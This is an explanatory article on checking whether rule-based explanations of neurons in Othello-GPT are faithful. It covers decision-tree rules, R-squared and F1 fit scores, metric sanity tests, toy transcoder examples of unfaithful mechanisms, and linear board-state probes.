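# Checking whether an explanation of a neuron is faithful: fit scores, board-state and flipped probes, and causal interventions in Othello-GPT

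## Othello-GPT and how a rule for a neuron is learned

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal calculations. One common approach is to look for a short description of the inputs that make a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number, produce a large value. Such a description can predict the neuron's output well and still be wrong about what the neuron computes. This mistake is hard to catch in a language model because nobody has an independent account of what the neuron does. Board games make better test cases because their rules are fixed and a short program can work out the facts about any position.

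Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models, trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh and colleagues describe an automatic method for assigning each neuron a readable rule about the board, and they test the rules in several ways. Because the rules are exact statements about squares and discs, they can be checked in ways that looser descriptions of neurons cannot.

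### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The examples below name each square by a letter for its row, from A at the top to H at the bottom, and a digit for its column, from 0 at the left to 7 at the right (some papers number the columns from 1). The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E3 and black on D3 and E4.

A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line, with no gaps, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line may run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. All the enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. Black moves first and can open with C4, which encloses the white disc on D4 between black discs on C4 and E4, so D4 turns black. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can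 move.

A square is therefore a legal move if it is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions, a run of opposing discs begins next to it and ends at one of the mover's own discs. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) call each such configuration a board pattern and count 1,036 of them, 15 to 18 per square.

Whether a move is legal depends only on the current position, but that position is awkward to recover from a list of moves. The occupied squares are easy to find, since a filled square stays filled. The colours of the discs are harder to work out, because a disc can flip many times in a game and a move in one corner can flip discs several squares away.

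### The model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play. The vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square except the four in the centre. Given the moves so far, the network produces a score, called a logit, for each of these squares, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next move. Since the training games contain no strategy, a perfect predictor would spread its probability over the legal moves and assign zero to all others.

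The network was not given the rules, the board, or even the fact that some squares are neighbours. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether memorised games could explain this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

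The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. For each move in the list it carries along a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. A layer does so in two stages. First, eight attention heads bring in information from earlier moves. Then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward block) processes each position in the list on its own. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two stages of layer *l* in this way, with slightly fuller notation:

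$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h}\mathrm{Att}_{h}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Both stages add their output to the vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. A researcher can therefore measure how much any one component added in any one direction.

A neuron, in everything that follows, is one unit in an MLP block. Each block has 2,048 of them, which makes 16,384 in the whole network. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a neuron does the following:

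$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x^{\text{mid}} + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

The input weights, w_in, are 512 numbers that determine what the neuron responds to. Their product with the residual stream is large when the stream points in the same direction as the weights. GELU, a smooth curve, leaves large positive products almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when *a* is high. The neuron then multiplies its output weights, w_out, by *a* and adds the result to the stream. Both sets of weights stay the same from game to game, and only the activation varies. If adding w_out raises the logit for C0, the neuron makes C0 a more likely prediction each time it fires. It may also affect the prediction indirectly, through neurons in later layers that respond to what it added.

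With these dimensions, the neurons' input and output weights come to about 16.8 million numbers, two thirds of the model's parameters, and the attention heads have about 8.4 million more. The total agrees with the 25 million parameters that Lin and colleagues report.

Researchers use probes to find out what the residual stream contains. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen property, such as the colour of the disc on D1, from a model's activations. Li and colleagues could read the board accurately only with a non-linear probe. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe is enough if each square is labelled as mine, theirs or empty, relative to the player about to move (their paper uses "yours" for "theirs"). Relative labels suit a network that predicts moves for both sides, because swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into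 legal moves for White.

The first hint of this came from neuron 1393 in layer 5. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier write-up of the same line of work, Nanda noticed that this neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was. With relative labels, both conditions become "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". Nanda's fuller reading added the condition that C0 is empty.

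### From board positions to a rule

Singh and colleagues automated this kind of reading for whole layers. Their method starts by describing each position with 320 features, each of which is either true or false:

- 192 features give the state of the squares, with one each for mine, theirs and empty on all 64 squares.
- 64 features mark the square of the latest move.
- 64 features mark the squares whose discs flipped on that move.

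Replaying the game is enough to compute all of these features. They describe the true board and do not depend on the network's internal representation of it. The network supplies only the prediction target, the neuron's activation at each position.

For each neuron, Singh and colleagues then fitted a regression tree to 6,000 games. A regression tree sorts examples by a series of yes/no questions. The fitting procedure starts with all the positions in one group and tries splitting them on each feature. It keeps the feature that leaves the activations in the two new groups closest to their group averages, usually measured by squared error. It then splits each group the same way. When the splitting stops, the final groups are the leaves of the tree, and the prediction for any position is the average activation in its leaf.

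Several settings keep the trees small. The maximum depth is four, so a path to a leaf has at most four questions and a tree has at most 16 leaves. The procedure can split a group only if it holds at least 100 positions, and each leaf must keep at least 50, which prevents a few odd positions from producing their own rule. Singh and colleagues chose the number of games in a separate trial, training trees on between 60 and 30,000 games and scoring them on another 500. Performance had nearly levelled off by 6,000 games.

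A tree of this sort predicts a number, while a rule has to say whether the neuron is on or off. To get from one to the other, the method uses Otsu's threshold, a technique from image processing that separates dark pixels from light ones. It considers every possible cut through a set of values and picks the one that makes

$$p_{0}\,p_{1}\,(\mu_{0}-\mu_{1})^{2}$$

as large as possible. Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of values below and above the cut, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the two groups. The formula favours a cut that leaves the two averages far apart without reducing one of the groups to almost nothing. Leaves above the threshold count as "on" and the rest as "off".

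Each "on" leaf yields one clause of the rule. The clause is an AND of conditions, one for each question and answer on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf. If there are several "on" leaves, the rule is an OR of these ANDs. Othello's legality rule has the same form, since a move is legal if any of several patterns is present, and each pattern requires particular squares to be in particular states. Singh and colleagues also tried sparse linear models and an older rule-learning algorithm, but the trees did better on all their quantitative measures.

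Nanda's neuron shows what a small case looks like. A tree for it could first divide the positions by whether C0 is empty, then divide those with an empty C0 by whether D1 is theirs, and finally divide what remains by whether E2 is mine. Only the leaf with three "yes" answers would have a high average activation, and its path reads:

**C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine.**

The three squares lie next to each other on a diagonal. When the rule holds, the player to move can place a disc on C0 and enclose the opposing disc on D1, so the rule describes one of the patterns that make C0 a legal move.

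Suppose a neuron also responded to the next longer pattern on this diagonal, with opposing discs on D1 and E2 and one of the mover's own discs on F3. A tree of depth four is just deep enough to represent both patterns. The activations here are invented for illustration.

| Path to the leaf | Average activation | State |
|---|---|---|
| C0 is not empty | 0.0 | off |
| C0 is empty, D1 is not theirs | 0.0 | off |
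| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs, F3 is mine | 1.6 | on |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs, F3 is not mine | 0.1 | off |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs, E2 is mine | 2.0 | on |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs, E2 is not mine | 0.1 | off |

If each leaf counts once, a cut between 0.1 and 1.6 scores 0.68 on Otsu's formula and a cut between 1.6 and 2.0 scores 0.37. The method uses the lower cut because it scores higher, so both high leaves count as on. One of their paths contains a redundant condition, because a square that is mine cannot be theirs. The last step of the method merges redundant conditions like this one. The resulting rule is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" OR "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine", and C0 is a legal move if either clause is true.

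If the diagonal in this example had a third opposing disc, the pattern would have five conditions, too many for a single path in a tree of depth four. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees of this depth may describe neurons with such long conditions poorly. A weak rule can therefore result from a tree that was too shallow, even when the neuron follows a definite rule.

A binary version of the method labels a neuron "on" at every position where its activation exceeds 0.1 of its maximum, then trains a tree to predict that label. This removes the need for Otsu's threshold but changes what counts as "on". A tenth of the maximum is a low threshold for a neuron with a few extreme activations, and the tree treats a position just above it the same as one at the maximum. The regression tree keeps these differences in strength until its last steps, so the two versions can produce different rules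 for the same neuron, even from the same games.

Singh and colleagues obtained close-fitting trees for a little under half of the neurons in layer 5. They also released a Python tool that looks up the neurons associated with a given board pattern, and proposed it as a benchmark for other interpretability methods. Its value as a benchmark depends on whether the rules describe the neurons correctly.

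### Prediction and mechanism

A rule from a tree describes which facts about the board accompany a high activation in random legal games. Many of these facts are correlated. For example, a disc that flipped on the opponent's latest move is now always theirs. A corner can be occupied only if at least one of its three neighbours is, as Nanda points out in discussing how probes can go wrong. The tree-fitting procedure picks the feature that best divides the activations, but the neuron may respond to a different property that usually occurs with it.

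Even a rule with exactly the right squares can attribute to a neuron a computation that happens in an earlier layer. A neuron that fires if and only if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine might read three separate directions in the residual stream and combine them itself. Alternatively, an earlier layer might already have combined them and written a single direction for "C0 is legal along this diagonal", which the neuron merely passes on. The tree and its score would be the same in both cases.

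Olah (2025) discusses this difficulty as mechanistic faithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. He focuses on transcoders, simplified substitutes that researchers train to reproduce the output of part of a network. A transcoder may produce that output by a different mechanism from the original, and Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list by different steps. Similarly, a rule for a neuron is mechanistically faithful if it describes the computation that the model performs, and not only its inputs and outputs. Predictive accuracy is a weaker property because it requires only that the rule and the neuron agree on the positions in the sample.

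In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the steps in between match as well. Under the definition they adopt for explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is more faithful the closer its predicted intermediate values at each layer are to the model's own, over a stated distribution of inputs. Agreement on naturally occurring inputs, such as ordinary games, shows only that the explanation fits what one observes. Gauderis and colleagues argue that, to support a causal claim, the comparison must include cases in which someone has intervened on the model.

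Some evidence suggests that the gap between the two properties is more than theoretical. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, used a toy model whose true computation was known. Transcoders that span several layers could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid the steps that produced it. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this rewriting. The result does not carry over directly to decision trees, but limiting a tree to four conditions also favours short explanations, and the fitting procedure does not compare the tree with the network's weights.

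The rule for Nanda's neuron may correctly describe when the neuron fires but leave out part of what it does. The neuron's output weights strongly raise the logit of C0, as the rule would suggest, but they also slightly raise the logit of D1, which is occupied whenever the rule holds and so cannot be a legal move.

Singh and colleagues used three kinds of check. Fit scores, such as R-squared and F1, measure how well a rule predicts the neuron's activation on sample positions. Probe agreement measures the overlap between the board features in the rule and those that the neuron's input weights point to. Those weights are read through a board-state probe, which classifies squares as mine, theirs or empty, and a flipped probe, which detects whether a disc changed owner on the latest move. Interventions alter the network as it runs. Replacement substitutes the rule's predicted activation for the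 real one, while ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average to measure what the model loses.

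## What fit scores measure and what they miss

A fit score compares a neuron's activations at a set of positions with the activations that a rule predicts at those positions. It uses no other information about the network. Singh and colleagues use R-squared for their regression trees and F1 for their binary trees.

### The formulas

Let $a_i$ be the neuron's activation at position $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the tree's prediction, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over all positions. Then

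$$R^{2} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and a tree that does no better than the constant guess scores 0. On positions outside the training data, the score can be negative. A tree that scores 0.7 removes 70% of the squared error, but its typical error is still √0.3, or about 0.55, times the activation's standard deviation.

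F1 needs only counts. Let TP be the number of positions where the rule and the neuron are both on, FP the number where only the rule is on, and FN the number where only the neuron is. Precision is the share of the rule's positive predictions that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the rule covers, TP/(TP + FN). F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

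F1 does not count positions where the rule and the neuron are both off, so correctly predicting that a neuron is off does not raise a rule's score, even if the neuron is almost always off. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.7 means that 30% of the rule's positive predictions are wrong and that the rule misses 30% of the neuron's firings.

### How well the rules fit

In layer 5, the regression trees reach an R-squared above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 44.6%. Singh and colleagues also chart the counts at cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.9, but their text gives only the count for 0.7. That cutoff is arbitrary, since a neuron that scores 0.69 follows its rule about as closely as one that scores 0.71. The choice affects more than the count, because Singh and colleagues also use the cutoff to select neurons for the experiments in which they replace whole groups of neurons with their trees.

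The well-fitted neurons cluster in layers 5 and 6, where earlier work found neurons that respond to legal-move patterns. Layers 0 to 4 appear to build up the board state in a more distributed way, and fewer of their neurons follow a compact rule. Singh and colleagues left layer 7 out of the replacement experiments because it seems to clean up the final output and simple rules do not explain it well.

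They compared the trees with two simpler methods, giving each the same board features. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which forces most of them to zero. It predicts an activation by adding up the contributions of the few features that remain. RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction) is an older algorithm that learns an ordered list of AND rules for a yes/no target. The regression trees had higher R-squared scores than lasso, and the binary trees had higher F1 scores than RIPPER. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 UCLA thesis, also uses trees scored by F1 to evaluate learned features of a 6 × 6 Othello model.

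The trees' lead over lasso is some evidence about the neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds independently at half of the positions. A tree that checks all three conditions predicts this neuron exactly. The best weighted sum predicts 0.5 when all three hold, 0.25 when two hold, 0 when one holds and −0.25 when none does, which gives an R-squared of 3/7, or 0.43. Neurons that respond to combinations of squares should therefore produce the kind of gap that Singh and colleagues found. The lead over RIPPER is weaker evidence, because RIPPER's rules and the trees' rules both amount to ORs of ANDs. RIPPER's lower scores probably reflect the way it searches for rules.

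### Sanity checks on the scores

Researchers have graded descriptions of neurons with many metrics, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of these metrics. In their opening example, a neuron that fires on pictures of pets is shown two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" is too broad, but it has perfect recall because it covers every picture on which the neuron fires. "Dog" misses the cat, so it is too narrow, but its precision is perfect because the neuron fires on both dogs.

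Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests of whether a metric penalises descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. Both start with a description that matches the neuron and a label for each input that records whether the description applies. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on real neurons and probes in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on idealised neurons that match a concept exactly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of the neurons in every version.

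| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall | pass | pass |
| Intersection over union | Inputs where both are on, divided by inputs where either is | pass | pass |
| Pearson correlation | Strength of the straight-line relation between label and activation | pass | pass |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the two lists of numbers | pass | pass |
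| AUPRC | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | pass | pass |
| Recall | Share of the neuron's firings covered | pass | fail |
| AUC | Chance of ranking a random "on" input above a random "off" one | pass | fail |
| Precision | Share of positive labels on which the neuron fires | fail | pass |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the label minus the average without it | fail | pass |
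| Accuracy | Share of inputs where both agree | fail | fail |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between ranks | fail | fail |

The other seven were variants of these metrics or gave borderline results, and none passed outright. Some failed completely. For example, adding the extra labels did not lower recall for any neuron. One of the variants, which language model researchers often use to save effort, computes Pearson correlation on a sample that is half top activations and half random inputs. It fails the extra-labels test, although Pearson correlation passes on a uniform sample.

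Most of the failures come from neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron is on at 5 of 10,000 positions, and a rule predicts that it is on at those 5 and at 5 others. The rule is right at 9,995 positions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, although half of its positive predictions are wrong. Its F1 is 0.67.

These results support the choice of F1. R-squared was not among the 18 metrics, but for a regression tree on its own training data it equals the square of the Pearson correlation between predictions and activations, and Pearson correlation passed. Direct calculation also shows that for a neuron that is on at 1% of positions, R-squared falls from 1 to about 0.5 in either test. In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function they already knew and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation had the highest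 average score, 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.09 for Spearman correlation. They suggest that metrics lose useful information when they reduce activations to on and off, which is a reason to prefer the regression trees to the binary ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. The tests check only whether the score falls when a description gets worse, and a fall of 0.001 is enough to pass. Even with a metric that passes, a rule with a serious omission can lose only a few hundredths and easily clear a cutoff such as 0.7.

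### Rare patterns

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on pattern A, which occurs at 9% of positions, and on pattern B, which occurs at 1%. The patterns never occur together, and the activation is 0 everywhere else. A tree that tests only for pattern A has two leaves. The leaf for A correctly predicts 1. The other leaf covers the remaining 91% of positions, including all those with B, and predicts their average activation, 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011.

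The average squared error comes almost entirely from B:

$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.011)^2 + 0.90 \times (0 - 0.011)^2 \approx 0.0099$$

The average activation is 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and

$$R^{2} \approx 1 - \frac{0.0099}{0.09} \approx 0.89$$

F1 is even higher, at 0.95, because precision is 1 and recall is 0.9. Yet the tree is wrong at every position with pattern B, where it predicts almost no activation and the neuron fires fully. If B is another way of making the same move legal, the rule misses a whole part of the neuron's role despite its high scores.

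If the neuron's activation on the rare pattern B is 3 instead of 1, the R-squared of the same tree drops to 0.46, because R-squared uses the squared error. F1 stays at 0.95 because it depends only on whether the neuron was on. A rule with a high F1 and a much lower R-squared may therefore be missing a few strong responses.

The limits on tree size make such omissions likely. Depth is more of a constraint than the minimum of 50 positions per leaf, since 6,000 games hold roughly 360,000 positions and a pattern at 1% of them would appear about 3,600 times. Suppose a tree tests for the diagonal pattern of Nanda's neuron (C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine). A row pattern also makes C0 legal (C0 is empty, C1 is theirs, C2 is mine). On the branch where C0 is empty and D1 is theirs but E2 is not mine, the tree has already used three of its four splits. The last split can test C1 or C2, but not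 both, so the tree cannot isolate the row pattern there.

### Correlated features

A disc that has just flipped is always theirs, so "D1 flipped" implies "D1 is theirs". The reverse does not hold, because the disc may already have been theirs. In an invented example of 1,000 positions, D1 flipped on the latest move in 200, was theirs without having just flipped in 10, and was not theirs in 790. The table gives the R-squared of two one-condition rules for three possible neurons.

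| Activation when D1 flipped / is theirs but did not flip / is not theirs | Rule "D1 is theirs" | Rule "D1 flipped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 / 0.4 / 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

For the neurons in the first two rows, one rule is exactly right and the other describes the wrong property, but the wrong rule still scores 0.94. The two rules differ at only 10 positions in 1,000. If random play never produced such positions, the rules would score the same no matter how many random games we used.

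The neuron in the last row responds to both facts. Its activation is 0.4 when D1 is theirs, plus another 0.6 if the disc has just flipped. A regression tree limited to one question would choose "D1 flipped", which has the higher score. The binary version of the method would choose "D1 is theirs", because it treats any activation above a tenth of the maximum as fully on. An activation of 0.4 therefore counts as on, which gives "D1 is theirs" an F1 of 1, against 0.98 for "D1 flipped". Each method's chosen rule would have a near-perfect score.

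The sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues do not remove this problem. "Flipped" is a narrower version of "theirs", so the first row is a mild case of missing labels, and R-squared falls as it should, but only by 0.06. A sound metric will rank the right rule above the wrong one if someone tests both on enough positions that distinguish them, but a high score for one rule does not show that a correlated rule would score lower.

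Singh and colleagues also trained regression trees on Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which they obtained by projecting the residual stream onto probe directions. These trees performed about as well as those trained on the true board. Decoding has the same weakness as prediction, because a regression probe can recover a property accurately from the residual stream even when changing the activations along the probe's direction fails to steer the model.

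### What the neuron writes

R-squared and F1 depend on a neuron's activation *a*, but not on its output weights, w_out, or anything else downstream. Reversing the sign of all 512 output weights would reverse the neuron's direct effect on every logit without changing its fit scores.

Singh and colleagues found a milder form of this when they looked for neurons that respond to a flip on G2. They ranked neurons by the F1 of their trees for "G2 is flipped", then compared the output weights of the top four with the probe directions. Two of the neurons wrote "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, the expected update after a flip. The other two did different things related to G2. The high F1 scores identified neurons that fire almost exclusively when G2 flips, but such neurons need not share a function. Even when two neurons fit a rule equally well, one can promote a move that the other suppresses.

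A different fit score would not remove this limit, which comes from the kind of explanation being scored. Oikarinen and colleagues restrict their framework to "input-based explanations", which approximate the function from an input to the neuron's activation, and treat descriptions of a neuron's output separately. A fit score of this type can support "Fires when D1 is theirs", which is input-based, but not "Makes C0 a more likely move", which describes the neuron's output.

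### The same outputs by other means

Toy models can show how an explanation with a perfect fit gets the mechanism wrong, because their designers know the true mechanism in advance.

Olah starts with a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough, with ReLU as the function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

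$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

He then trained a transcoder to reproduce the network's output, with a sparsity penalty for using many features at once. Each number in the random inputs was either zero or drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Under these conditions, the transcoder recovered the ReLU terms in the formula almost exactly.

Next, Olah made one particular input recur: a list *p* with 1 in the first three places and 0 in the rest. With *p* as 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an additional feature with the contribution

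$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where λ and *b* are learned numbers. This feature responds to *p* and outputs *p*. The original network has no such component and handles the three numbers separately, on *p* as on any other input. The sparsity penalty accounts for the difference. Handling the numbers separately takes three active features on *p*, while the new feature does the whole job alone. Olah found that such features appeared only with both repetition and a penalty, and that the product of the two determined how strong the effect was.

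The feature looks correct at *p* itself. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, values chosen here for simplicity, it outputs exactly 1 in each of the three places. If the first number drops to 0.9, the true network returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The feature on its own returns 0.9 in all three, because its outputs can only change together, while the network's can change separately.

To fix this, Olah proposes comparing the Jacobians of the transcoder and the network. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the network's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input, whereas the memorising feature fills in off-diagonal entries in the transcoder's. Penalising the difference between the Jacobians removed that feature in the toy problem, although some of the remaining features stayed slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary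 and notes that an exact match may be the wrong target in real networks, where neurons often carry parts of several features at once.

Random Othello games contain repeated inputs too. There are four possible first moves and three replies to each, so 6,000 games include each two-move opening about 500 times, ten times the minimum leaf size. The fitting procedure would allow a tree to have a leaf for just one opening position. Trees also have no Jacobian to compare, because their predictions change in jumps. The nearest equivalent would be altering one square at a time and checking whether the tree and the neuron change together, but ordinary games rarely allow this.

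The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* has two layers, and the mismatch concerns the steps between them. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer handle the XORs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

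If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1 and the other is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The same holds for *g* and *h* with *c* and *d*. A neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

A cross-layer transcoder can write to later layers directly from its first-layer features. Trained on all 16 possible inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table. Four of them matched the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. A transcoder restricted to one layer at a time kept the two steps, and its second-layer features read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. The usual penalty favours the shortcut because it increases only a little when a feature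 that is already active writes to a further layer. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together, so adding a second vector of equal length multiplies it by √2 rather than doubling it.

An intervention reveals the transcoder's error despite its perfect fit. Let *a* and *c* be +1 and *b* and *d* be −1, so that *e* and *g* are both 1 and the answer is 1. Setting *e* to zero during the computation changes the network's answer to 0, but the transcoder's answer stays at 1 because it is computed directly from the inputs. Testing more inputs could not have revealed this, since the fit already covered all 16. The evidence from real language models is weaker. The two types of transcoder sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, but there is no known mechanism to check them against.

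A decision tree for a neuron in layer 5 predicts the neuron's activation from facts about the board. By design, it leaves out the five layers of attention heads and neurons in between. The rule can still be correct if it is meant only to describe when the neuron fires. The tree's structure is also not evidence of how the model computes the activation. A tree checks conditions one after another, but a neuron could implement "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" by adding 1 for each condition that holds and subtracting 2 from the total, which gives a positive result only when all three hold.

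Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, by removing everything else and running what remained. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

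These interpretations describe different computations. XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute it by checking whether either "a but not b" or "b but not a" holds, or by checking that at least one input is true and then ruling out the case where both are. The two methods produce the same truth table through different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, which required a proposed algorithm and the network to respond alike when the researchers changed their internal states. This did not single out one explanation either. They tested only two candidate algorithms in this way, and both fitted the network perfectly, at a combined total of 159 different sets of locations.

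The number of explanations grew with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. Othello-GPT has to predict 60 squares with shared components, which may also reduce the number of valid explanations, but nobody has counted them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results from such small networks may not carry over to large transformers. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

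### The case for fit scores

Fit scores take little compute. Once researchers have recorded a network's activations on a few thousand games, they can score new rules for all 16,384 neurons without running the network again. An intervention requires new runs for each neuron or group of neurons tested, and researchers must also choose what to replace the real activations with.

A low score is more conclusive than a high one. If a rule has an R-squared of 0.2 on ordinary games, it fails to account for most of the neuron's variation in the situations the network was trained for, so it can't be a good description of the neuron, whatever else is argued about mechanisms. But the low score rules out only that rule. Singh and colleagues suggest that the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 without a well-fitting tree probably take part in more distributed computations or ones that follow no rule, but some of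 them may follow definite rules that are too long for the trees to capture.

For some purposes, prediction is enough. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that accepts several incompatible explanations if each predicts the behaviour or helps to control it. A researcher who wants to find positions where a neuron fires can use a rule with a high R-squared without knowing how the neuron works, as long as the positions resemble those in the random games used to score the tree.

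Fit to activations is also a stricter test than fit to final moves. Olah remarks that transcoders that replace one layer at a time must match the true residual stream after every step, which limits how much their mechanism can differ from the model's, just as two sorting algorithms whose memory agreed after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. Neuron activations are also intermediate values, so accurate rules for most neurons in successive layers would rule out many more wrong accounts of the network than accurate predictions of its legal moves would. In Othello-GPT, the rules still leave considerable room for a wrong account, because more than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no rule above the cutoff and the layers that build the board have fewer well-fitted neurons.

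## The board-state and flipped probes

Probes can show which facts the network represents and in what form, which a fit score cannot. A linear probe assigns each fact, such as "D1 is theirs", a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can then compare that direction with a neuron's input weights. The comparison is only useful if the direction is reliable. A probe can accurately predict a property from the activations even if the network never uses that property, so researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy with suitable baselines and test its directions causally.

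### How a linear probe works

The board-state probe for one square consists of three lists of 512 weights, one each for mine, theirs and empty. It multiplies each list with the residual stream *x* and converts the three products into probabilities with softmax:

$$P(\text{mine}) = \frac{e^{\,w_{\text{mine}}\cdot x}}{e^{\,w_{\text{mine}}\cdot x}+e^{\,w_{\text{theirs}}\cdot x}+e^{\,w_{\text{empty}}\cdot x}}$$

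The formulas for theirs and empty have the same form. Only the differences between the lists matter, as the ratio of two probabilities shows:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mine})}{P(\text{theirs})} = (w_{\text{mine}}-w_{\text{theirs}})\cdot x$$

Adding the same vector to all three lists leaves every probability unchanged, so two directions are enough to describe a square. Nanda used "mine minus theirs" and "empty minus the average of mine and theirs". For 64 squares, that makes 128 directions, a quarter of the stream's 512 dimensions.

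Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer. They had 3.5 million games available, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. They measured the probes' accuracy on 1,000 held-out games.

Researchers use linear probes because a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations, replay the game and report the board, even if the network had never computed it. A linear probe can only form weighted sums. A neuron also begins by forming a weighted sum of the residual stream, so a single neuron can read any property that a linear probe can in one step. This shared form allows researchers to use probe directions to interpret a neuron's weights.

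The directions are also fairly stable from layer to layer. Nanda trained a probe on the stream after layer 6 and found that it worked well after layer 4 too. Later work often probes at just one layer. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, reads the stream after layer 5 because the probes are accurate there.

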